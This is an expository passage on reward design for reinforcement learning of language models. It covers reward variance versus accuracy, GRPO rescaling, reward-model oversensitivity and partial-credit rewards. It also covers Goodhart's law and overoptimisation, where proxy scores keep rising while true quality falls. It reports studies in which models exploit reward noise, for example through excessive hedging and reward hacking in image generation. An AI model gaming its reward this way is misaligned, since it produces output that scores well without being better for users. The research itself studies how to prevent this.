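The second theorem compares two rewards for the same tabular policy. One is perfectly accurate, but its scores are so close together that t can be as long as we like. The other orders at most 2/N of all pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible outputs, yet its training time is at most

constant / π₀(y* | x)

where y* is an output whose true quality is more than γ above the starting average.

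The inaccurate reward scores y* far above all the other outputs and misorders every pair that doesn't include it. With ten outputs, it gets 9 of the 45 pairs right. This is a more extreme version of scorer B from the worked example. The full theorem shows that both fast and slow rewards exist at almost every level of accuracy, so low accuracy isn't an advantage in itself.

The theorem is also relevant to the strong form of the claim, because the time limit is inversely proportional to the starting probability of y*. Suppose a reward gives 1 to the best 0.1% of a model's outputs and 0 to the rest. It never ranks a worse output above one of the best, but its variance is only 0.001, and most batches of samples contain nothing for the model to learn from.

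According to the third theorem, which of two rewards is better can depend on the starting policy. For example, two rewards might each give 1 to a different good output and −1 to everything else. A policy that often produces the first output and almost never produces the second learns quickly from the first reward and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces the second output and almost never the first, even if both policies start with the same average quality.

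### Seven rewards for one model

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. They compared seven rewards. Five were reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences, and these differed only in the share of prompts whose training pairs were Pythia's own outputs rather than answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The other two were ArmoRM itself and a version of ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the training prompts, which leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged.

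They scaled each of the seven rewards to a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 outputs to 500 prompts. Reward variance is then roughly the share of a reward's total variance that comes from differences between outputs to the same prompt.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
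| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained Pythia against each reward with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each output's reward with those of other outputs to the same prompt. Training on the compressed ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than training on the reward model in the first row, even though that model ranked a third of pairs incorrectly. During the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy even raised ArmoRM's scores faster than training on ArmoRM itself. About three quarters of ArmoRM's variance was between prompts, which doesn't help a model choose among answers to the same prompt.

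The proxies' advantage faded with longer training. True quality levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, while the proxy scores kept improving. Accurate rewards also tended to reach a given level of true quality with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. Accuracy therefore still protects against overoptimisation, and it matters more for developers who plan to train for a long time than for those who will stop early.

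Across the first six rewards, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on Pythia's outputs. But the five trained reward models rank in the same order on both measures, so comparing them can't show which property mattered. The negative correlation comes mainly from the compressed ArmoRM, which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

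Reward variance was a much weaker predictor of the gain in three similar experiments with the smaller Pythia-1B, with correlations of 0.409, 0.259 and 0.391. In the second of these, the five trained reward models had nearly the same variance, so it could do little to distinguish them. An average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than variance alone in all four experiments, with correlations of 0.940, 0.892, 0.286 and 0.732. These correlations are imprecise because each experiment compared only six rewards, but they suggest that a developer should check both variance and accuracy.

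### Different models need different rewards

Razin and colleagues also trained several language models against four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true quality for three of the language models, averaged over three runs.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
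| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

No reward model was best for training all three language models. On RewardBench, a standard test of accuracy, RM-Tulu-V2-8B scores 74.5 and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scores 90.9. Yet RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for training the fine-tuned Llama model and the worst for training the Instruct version.

A wide spread of rewards isn't enough. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' outputs, and it never produced the largest gain in true quality.

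A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score can't capture this dependence on the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores predict best-of-n performance well, but that training results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* finds that ranking accuracy predicts the gains from training much less well when measured on prompts not used in training.

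### What happens when training rescales the rewards

Many developers now use GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of answers to a prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO uses the advantage instead of the raw reward in the update. In the three-answer example, a group with one copy of each answer has advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 under both the wide and the compressed reward, so the 50-fold difference in speed disappears. GRPO would also cancel the factor of 0.001 in the compressed ArmoRM, because the factor is the same for every answer to a prompt.

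Razin and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment with GRPO, but they did repeat the comparison of public reward models. For Pythia-1B, the best teacher was GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had the lowest reward variance of the four. For the fine-tuned Llama model, the differences between the four were no larger than the variation between runs. Razin and colleagues appear to have drawn only two answers per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, rescaling keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the size of the difference has no effect.

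Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can speed up learning. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, studied rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When these rewards vary little on a prompt, the training objective is also less curved, so it is safe to take the larger step that rescaling provides. They prove that rescaling speeds up convergence when the average standard deviation is below 0.4, assuming that each question has a single correct answer and that learning one question doesn't interfere with another. On mathematics problems, rescaling helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no clear difference at 7 billion.

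But rescaling can't create differences between equal rewards, so if every answer in a group is correct, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a reward of this kind. The same reward became less informative as the model improved.

Rescaling also enlarges meaningless differences. If two equally good answers score 0.501 and 0.499, GRPO makes that gap as large as any other. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking in image generation to it, where a model earns higher scores without making better pictures. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) finds that two popular image rewards create the conditions for this by giving almost identical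 scores to different images for the same prompt. In text generation, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward was a noisy learned model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up GRPO by spreading the rewards further apart. For each group of eight answers, their method adjusts the rewards to maximize their variance without changing their average or reversing the order of any two answers. When they trained a Pythia model with two reward models, true quality, again measured by ArmoRM, rose faster than under ordinary GRPO.

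They attribute the improvement to higher reward variance. But GRPO cancels any uniform scaling of the scores, so the improvement must come from a change in the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. The adjusted scores take at most three values: the maximum, the minimum and one in between. The method therefore removes many small differences and enlarges others, and either change could explain the faster learning.

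### Useful differences and noise

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the source of the variance matters more than the amount. Differences in score between better and worse answers help training, but differences between equally good answers are noise that a model can learn to exploit.

One example is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave a score of −1.3 to the answer Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Both answers are correct, but Farah scored slightly below Jack Sock, a wrong answer that received −18.8.

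Two measures separate the useful differences from the noise. Both treat a gap of ε or less as a tie:

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε), given that a is better than b

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε), given that a and b are equally good

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. With ε = 3, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% on the Wimbledon question but a specificity of 25%, so its oversensitivity was 75%. Most tests of reward models don't detect oversensitivity because they treat one answer in each pair as better.

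A reward can have perfect discriminative ability and still be highly oversensitive. Suppose bad answers score 0 and good answers score 1, with noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 added to every score. A good answer then always beats a bad one, but two good answers almost never get the same score. Raising ε, the largest difference at which two scores count as tied, makes the reward more specific but less discriminative, and the average of specificity and discriminative ability can't exceed 5/6. Setting every score above 0.5 to 1 and every other score to 0 makes both perfect.

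The noise matters more as the model improves. When half of its answers are good, this reward's variance is 0.33, and three quarters of that comes from the real difference between good and bad answers. When 99% of its answers are good, the variance is 0.093, and about 89% of it is noise. Late in training, most comparisons are between two good answers, so the model mainly learns to produce answers whose scores the noise raises. The noise doesn't average out over many samples because it depends on features of the answer, such as its phrasing.

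### Grouping answers that are equally good

A developer doesn't know where the boundaries between levels of quality lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's uncertainty. They score each answer four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the network's units, and see how much the score varies. From this they calculate the probability that two answers' rewards differ by less than a chosen amount. They put answers in the same cluster only if this probability is high for every pair in it, then replace each answer's reward with the rank of its cluster. The extra scoring made training about 15% slower.

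On benchmark questions with several equally correct answers, clustering raised the average of specificity and discriminative ability for all four reward models tested. The loss of discriminative ability varied between models. For Skywork V1, specificity rose from 42.4% to 52.5% and discriminative ability fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. For GRM, specificity rose from 41.4% to 78.5%, but discriminative ability fell from 97.0% to 82.6%.

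To test whether oversensitivity harms training, they built reward models with a known flaw. In most of the preference pairs, the preferred answer followed instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the two answers were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". Models trained on the raw rewards got better at following instructions at first and then worse. With 20% hedging pairs, the models also hedged excessively, and one answered a riddle with "possibly" scattered throughout. Clustering reduced the hedging and preserved the ability to follow instructions.

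They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO against the four public reward models. Across 24 comparisons on instruction-following and mathematics tests, they count 10 clear improvements from clustering, no clear losses and 14 unclear results. But some of the improvements only made training less harmful. On one mathematics test, the model scored 47.2 before training. After training with GRM and the weaker KL penalty, it scored 39.5 with raw rewards and 45.9 with clustered rewards. In one of the unclear results, for Skywork V2, the average score was 51.6 with raw rewards and 33.4 with clustered rewards. The clustered scores varied widely across the three runs because in one of them the model started answering the example questions in its prompt.

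These experiments used one language model and one training algorithm, and the theory assumes that quality comes in distinct levels. If quality varies continuously, clustering also discards real differences, much as the judge's ties did in Landesberg's study, and those may be the only differences left among the best answers. The width of the clusters therefore matters, and Viswanathan and colleagues based theirs on only 13 handwritten prompts.

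## When partial credit helps a metric and hurts a reward

A metric usually becomes more informative when it gives credit for partly correct answers. Suppose two early models fail every problem on a programming test, but one model's programs pass 60% of the checks and the other's pass 10%. A pass/fail score gives both models zero, while the share of checks passed shows which is ahead. *Signal and Noise* (2025) replaced the usual scores on several benchmarks with a continuous score based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

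A reward that accurately gives partial credit to half-right answers can make training worse. If a model often writes decent answers and rarely writes excellent ones, training may make decent answers nearly universal and excellent ones even rarer. A less accurate score that treats decent answers as failures can then be the better reward.

### How a decent answer crowds out the best one

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shuning Shang and colleagues, traces this effect to the update rule for tabular policies. Each answer has an adjustable number, its logit, which grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage (here, its reward minus the average reward). The best answer has the largest advantage, but multiplying by the probability favours answers the model already writes often.

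Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a prompt, with an average true quality of −0.62. The last two columns compare an accurate reward with one that scores the mediocre answer as −1.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Logit growth, accurate reward | Logit growth, mediocre answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.284 | −0.004 |
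| Bad | 0.79 | −1 | −0.300 | −0.016 |

Under the accurate reward, the mediocre answer's logit grows about 17 times as fast as the best answer's. The best answer's probability rises slightly at first, to 1.3%, because the bad answer's probability is falling. Then the mediocre answer becomes dominant, and the best answer's probability falls to about 0.06%. At that point, fewer than one in a hundred groups of 16 sampled answers would contain the best answer.

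With exact gradients and steps of size 1, the best answer needs roughly 10,000 steps to reach a probability of 50%. If the reward scores the mediocre answer as −1, the best answer needs fewer than 40. Its logit grows only a little faster at the start, but training no longer pushes the model towards the mediocre answer.

The inaccurate score would be a poor metric because it doesn't distinguish mediocre answers from bad ones. It would also be worse for selection. With ten samples, best-of-n returns an average quality of 0.65 under the accurate score and −0.48 under the inaccurate one. The inaccurate reward trains faster even though its variance starts lower, at 0.04 compared with 0.54 for the accurate reward. Training on the accurate reward stalls later, when nearly every answer is mediocre and the variance collapses.

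### What the theorem assumes

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be as long as we like. They consider a single prompt, exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a policy in which changing one output's logit leaves the others alone. There is one best output, one mediocre output that is better than the starting average, and a set of bad outputs below that average. Let t₁ be the time that training on true quality needs to bring average quality within ε of the best output's, where ε is smaller than the gap between the best and mediocre outputs. Let t₂ be the time needed with a reward that is identical except that it gives the mediocre output the lowest score. Then for any T,

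t₁ − t₂ ≥ T

provided that the best output's starting probability is small enough.

In the full version, if p is that starting probability, t₁ is at least a constant times p^(−14/13), and t₂ is at most a constant times p^(−1). These exponents are close, so making p a thousand times smaller raises the guaranteed minimum of t₁/t₂ by a factor of only 1.7. The actual ratio can grow much faster. In the three-answer example, halving p raises t₁ from about 10,000 to about 44,000 steps but only doubles t₂.

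The full version also restricts the starting policy. For qualities of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad outputs must start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%. The mediocre output therefore starts above 90%. So the theorem shows that a model that already writes mostly mediocre answers can become even more fixed on them, but it doesn't prove that this will happen to a model with more varied answers. The paper's simulations suggest that it can, because training stalled when the mediocre output started at 50% and the best at 5% to 15%. The stall was longest when the best output was rarest.

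The training algorithm matters too. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies three options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From a bad start, standard policy-gradient training took over 7,000 steps to escape the trap. Bad options prolong the trap because they pull the average reward below the mediocre option's, which keeps the mediocre option's advantage positive. Mei and Osband change the update so that rare, worse-than-average options count for much less, and training then escapes far sooner with the same reward. They tested this on a small image-recognition network, not on a language model.

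### When the decent answer resembles the best one

In a real network, outputs share weights, so making one more likely also changes the others. Shang and colleagues represent each output y by a vector φ(y). Its logit then grows at the rate

Σ π(z) · advantage(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where the sum runs over all outputs z. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is positive when the model represents the two outputs similarly, zero when they are unrelated and negative when they are opposed.

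A program may use the right method but contain a small mistake. If the model represents this flawed program much like the corrected one, rewarding it also raises the corrected program's logit. Shang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the vectors, the long delay then disappears. If the similarity is high enough, giving the flawed program a low score prevents training from ever getting close to the best achievable quality.

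If the inner product is negative, making the mediocre output more likely makes the best output less likely, and the delay gets longer. From some starting points, average quality never even reaches the mediocre output's level, although the policy could in principle produce the best output almost every time.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on training and use this classification to adjust ranking accuracy. The examples here refer to the three-answer model, except the one about a very rare answer.

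| Effect | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A poor output gets the highest score | The bad answer outscores the best one, and training converges on it |
| Harmful | A likely poor output gets a middling score | The bad answer scores 0.9, and training stalls on it |
| Benign | A poor output gets the wrong score, but one still below average | The bad answer scores −0.9 instead of −1 |
| Benign | A very rare output gets the wrong score | The model almost never gives the answer, and training is short |
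| Beneficial | A likely mediocre output gets a low score | The mediocre answer scores −1 instead of 0.8 |

The proof that errors about rare outputs are harmless holds only for short training, because the starting probability it requires shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. With enough optimisation, a rare output with a very high score can still become the one the model mostly produces.

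### Two constraints in one request

Instruction following is a simple example because a request often contains several constraints that a program can check. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) reports two metrics, the share of constraints met and the share of answers that meet all of them, but finds a problem with using either as a reward. A reward based on the first is ambiguous, and one based on the second is often zero. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) rewards the fraction of constraints met, while *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training stage that gives a positive reward only when an answer meets every condition.

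Shang and colleagues compared the two designs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They took 4,000 prompts and added the same two constraints to each, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained the model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 answers per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, while the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could leave it meeting only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it to meet both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

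The all-or-nothing reward was unreliable, however. In the main setting, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs with this reward, and learned neither in the rest. For some other pairs of constraints with very unequal starting probabilities, the model learned both quickly with partial credit. With the all-or-nothing reward, it sometimes learned both quickly and sometimes failed, often because it almost never met both constraints at the start. Shang and colleagues chose pairs to illustrate these different outcomes, so the experiment shows that partial credit can stall learning but doesn't measure how often this happens.

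They also define true quality in this experiment as 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else. By that standard, the all-or-nothing reward is accurate, and partial credit makes the second kind of harmful error. If users value a half-right answer, partial credit is more accurate, and the all-or-nothing reward makes a beneficial error. The choice of definition doesn't affect training, which depends only on the scores.

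### When full success never appears

An all-or-nothing reward teaches nothing from a group of answers that all fail, because every advantage is then zero. If each answer succeeds with probability p, a group of K answers contains no success with probability

(1 − p)^K

*I-SDPO* (2026) calculates the probability that all 16 samples in a group fail when each succeeds with probability p. It is 0.3% at p = 0.3, 18.5% at p = 0.1, and over 98% at p = 0.001, so whether training gets started can depend on a few lucky samples.

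In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a reward for exactly matching the reference answer stayed at zero for several hundred steps. When the researchers switched to rewarding word overlap, the average reward was 0.23 at step five, with enough variation for the model to learn from. In *SETA* (2026), which trained agents to work in a computer terminal, partial credit for the share of tests passed also made more tasks useful, raising the proportion with meaningful differences in reward from 49% to 86%.

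But rewards that distinguish better attempts from worse ones don't guarantee full success. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles in an invented language. At first, the model solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Training with an all-or-nothing reward produced no progress. When the reward was the share of tests passed, that share rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

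Training with partial credit first and the all-or-nothing reward second worked. Partial credit was a poor final target, but the warm-up was necessary because it made complete solutions just common enough for the model to sometimes earn the all-or-nothing reward. After the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of puzzles for about 450 steps, then improved abruptly to nearly 100%.

### Programs that pass most of their tests

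A warm-up is less useful when the model already succeeds fairly often. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on ordinary programming problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one attempt and with 16, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Model and algorithm | All-or-nothing, 1 attempt | Partial credit, 1 attempt | All-or-nothing, 16 attempts | Partial credit, 16 attempts |
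|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, partial credit sped up the first model's early training, but the advantage had disappeared by the end. With 16 attempts, the all-or-nothing reward did about two points better in all four comparisons. Switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing a third of the way through made little difference.

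The share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct, which is why partial credit did not help more. In one problem, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program used a better approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Training on the share of tests passed makes the first program more likely and the second less likely, although the second needs only a small repair.

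Li, Liu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 392 problems where none of the model's sampled programs was fully correct. They had another language model compare each program with a correct one and label it as nearly right or as a dead end. In 57% of the problems, at least one dead end had a positive advantage while a nearly right program had a negative one. The updates from different programs largely cancelled out, and a training step on the whole group barely changed the probability of a correct program. The labels may contain mistakes, but the measured change in probability doesn't depend on them.

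The share of tests passed may still be a useful metric for comparing weak models. To be a good reward, it must give more credit to answers from which the model can easily reach a correct one. A pass/fail check is a coarser metric, but it never scores a program whose approach can't work above one that is nearly right, because both get zero.

How much partial credit to give also depends on how often the model succeeds. If half-right answers score 0.5, they have a positive advantage in a group of failures but a negative one once the group's average rises above 0.5. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write formal descriptions of what programs should do, replays sampled answers to find intermediate scores that raise the probability of partial progress when full successes are rare and lower it when they are common. This works only if full successes eventually appear.

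Some requirements may be too important for partial credit. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), an agent that meets 3 of 12 requested checks on a software project scores 0.25, but one that meets all 12 and breaks a single existing test scores 0. The agent can therefore learn from incomplete work but earns no reward for changes that damage the existing software.

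## How optimising a proxy drives it away from true quality

A reward that accurately ranks a model's outputs before training can become a poor measure of their quality once training has raised their scores. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated in 1975 about statistical regularities that policymakers try to use for control. The law covers several mechanisms. Some only make true quality rise more slowly than the proxy score, while others make true quality fall.

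### Selecting for noise and leaving the familiar range

Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms into four types in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the two that matter most here.

Regressional Goodhart comes from an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. If a score is true quality plus random noise, the highest-scoring outputs owe their scores partly to quality and partly to noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that average quality still rises steadily with the score under the normal model described earlier.

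If the noise has half the variance of quality, an output that scores three points above average is on average two points better than average, and one that scores six points above is four points better. The shortfall grows from one point to two, but quality still rises with the score, so such noise can't explain a fall in quality.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to outputs for which the proxy no longer tracks true quality as it did before. Suppose longer summaries in a reward model's training data are usually better because they leave out less, so the reward model learns to favour length. Training against this reward model then produces summaries longer than any in the data, and at some point the extra length makes them worse while their scores keep rising.

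*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two types. In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal without influencing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the proxy.

Best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if, somewhere in the ranking, higher-scoring outputs are worse on average. Extremal Goodhart can cause this, and so can misordering the best outputs, as scorer A does in the worked example. Noise can also cause it, but only if its distribution has a particular shape.

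### How much optimisation best-of-n applies

The formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Place every output on a scale from 0 to 1 by its score, so that an output at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the model writes. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore

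average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1) · average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n

because log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. This gives 0.19 nats at n = 2, 1.8 at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Sampling only from the top 1/n of outputs would cost log n, almost one nat more when n is large.

The formula assumes that no two draws tie. If a model always writes the same answer, the divergence is zero for any n.

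Because the divergence grows slowly with n, best-of-n is suitable only for mild optimisation. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Most later work starts from an experiment by Gao and colleagues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a policy-gradient method.

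The gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it wears off. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked it against a new experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

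In these formulas, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. A reinforcement learning run that peaks at 10 nats would therefore lose its whole gain by about 74 nats, if the formula still holds that far out.

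Larger proxies had a lower β, so their gold reward declined less under strong optimisation. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved along the curve but didn't produce a better curve. The researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

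Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold reward to regressional Goodhart, which lowers α. They attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mostly to extremal Goodhart, which they link to β. This is an interpretation of the curves, since the experiment didn't separate the mechanisms.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold standard and found that this curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. So the rise and fall in true quality seems more general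 than either formula.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true qualities of possible outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise average quality by more than

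σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible outputs that are candidate answers to a given prompt. The second limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and reveal nothing about the rest. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly log(pM), further optimisation has nothing more to gain from the data.

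Tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller proxies, with 8,192 answers sampled for each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold reward at any n grew roughly linearly with √log M (R² of 0.992), but log M fit almost as well (0.990), ahead of √M (0.803) and M (0.571). The sharply diminishing returns are clear, but the evidence for the square root is weaker and comes mainly from the larger proxies. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

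The rule sets an upper limit on quality but doesn't predict that quality will fall. To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy whose score is the expected quality of each output given the data. Within their model, optimising such a score harder can't lower average quality, but real reward models don't come with this guarantee. *Embedded Agency* similarly describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest type to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it.

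*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other ways true quality can change besides rising and then falling: it can improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, best-of-n made code worse from the start with three of the reward models. With one of those three, correctness had fallen by 17 percentage points at n = 32.

For answers that are either right or wrong, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* explains where these shapes come from. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. A second draw helps if right answers usually outscore wrong ones, so pairwise accuracy determines how the curve begins. At large n, the outcome depends on which group produces more extreme scores. If both groups have normally distributed scores,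 and wrong answers have a lower average but a wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up at about

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 270,000 if the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, but only about 23 if it is 1.4. Yet the reward ranks a right answer above a wrong one 74% of the time in the first case and 72% in the second, so a benchmark of pairwise accuracy would hardly distinguish them. The formula gives only the approximate peak. In the real data, which included 10,000 answers to each problem from each language model, right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often had a wider spread.

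### Why the tail of the error matters

Whether independent noise can make quality fall depends on the noise's tail, which is how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. Suppose half of a model's outputs are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. Each output's score is its quality plus an independent error. The table gives the chance that an output with a given score is good, for three error distributions.

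| Score | Normal (standard deviation 1) | Laplace (scale 1) | Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 73% | 55% |

An output with a score of 6 is either a good one with an error of 5 or a bad one with an error of 6. Under the normal distribution, an error of 6 is about 245 times less likely than an error of 5, so the output is almost certainly good. Under the Laplace distribution, whose tail shrinks exponentially, the larger error is 2.7 times less likely however high the score is. Student's t has a much heavier tail, so an error of 20 is nearly as likely as one of 19, and we can infer almost nothing about quality from a score of 20.

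Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when quality has upper and lower limits and the error is independent of quality. As n grows, the quality of best-of-n outputs approaches the maximum under normal errors and levels off under Laplace errors, never getting worse in either case. Under heavy-tailed errors such as Student's t, it returns to that of a random output.

The fall in best-of-n quality may begin only at an n too large to test. In simulations up to n = 512, quality fell at every tested correlation between score and quality when the errors had between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. A higher correlation only delayed the fall. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality didn't fall, although in theory it eventually must.

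El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens when a developer keeps only the top-scoring fraction of options. They also assume independent errors and reach these results:

- If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation between score and goal among the top options drops to exactly zero. Selecting harder is then useless but harmless.
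- If the goal is uniform and the error follows a power law with finite variance, the correlation among the top options becomes negative. The average goal falls back towards its value without any selection.
- If both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top options approaches 1. If the error has the heavier tail, it becomes negative.

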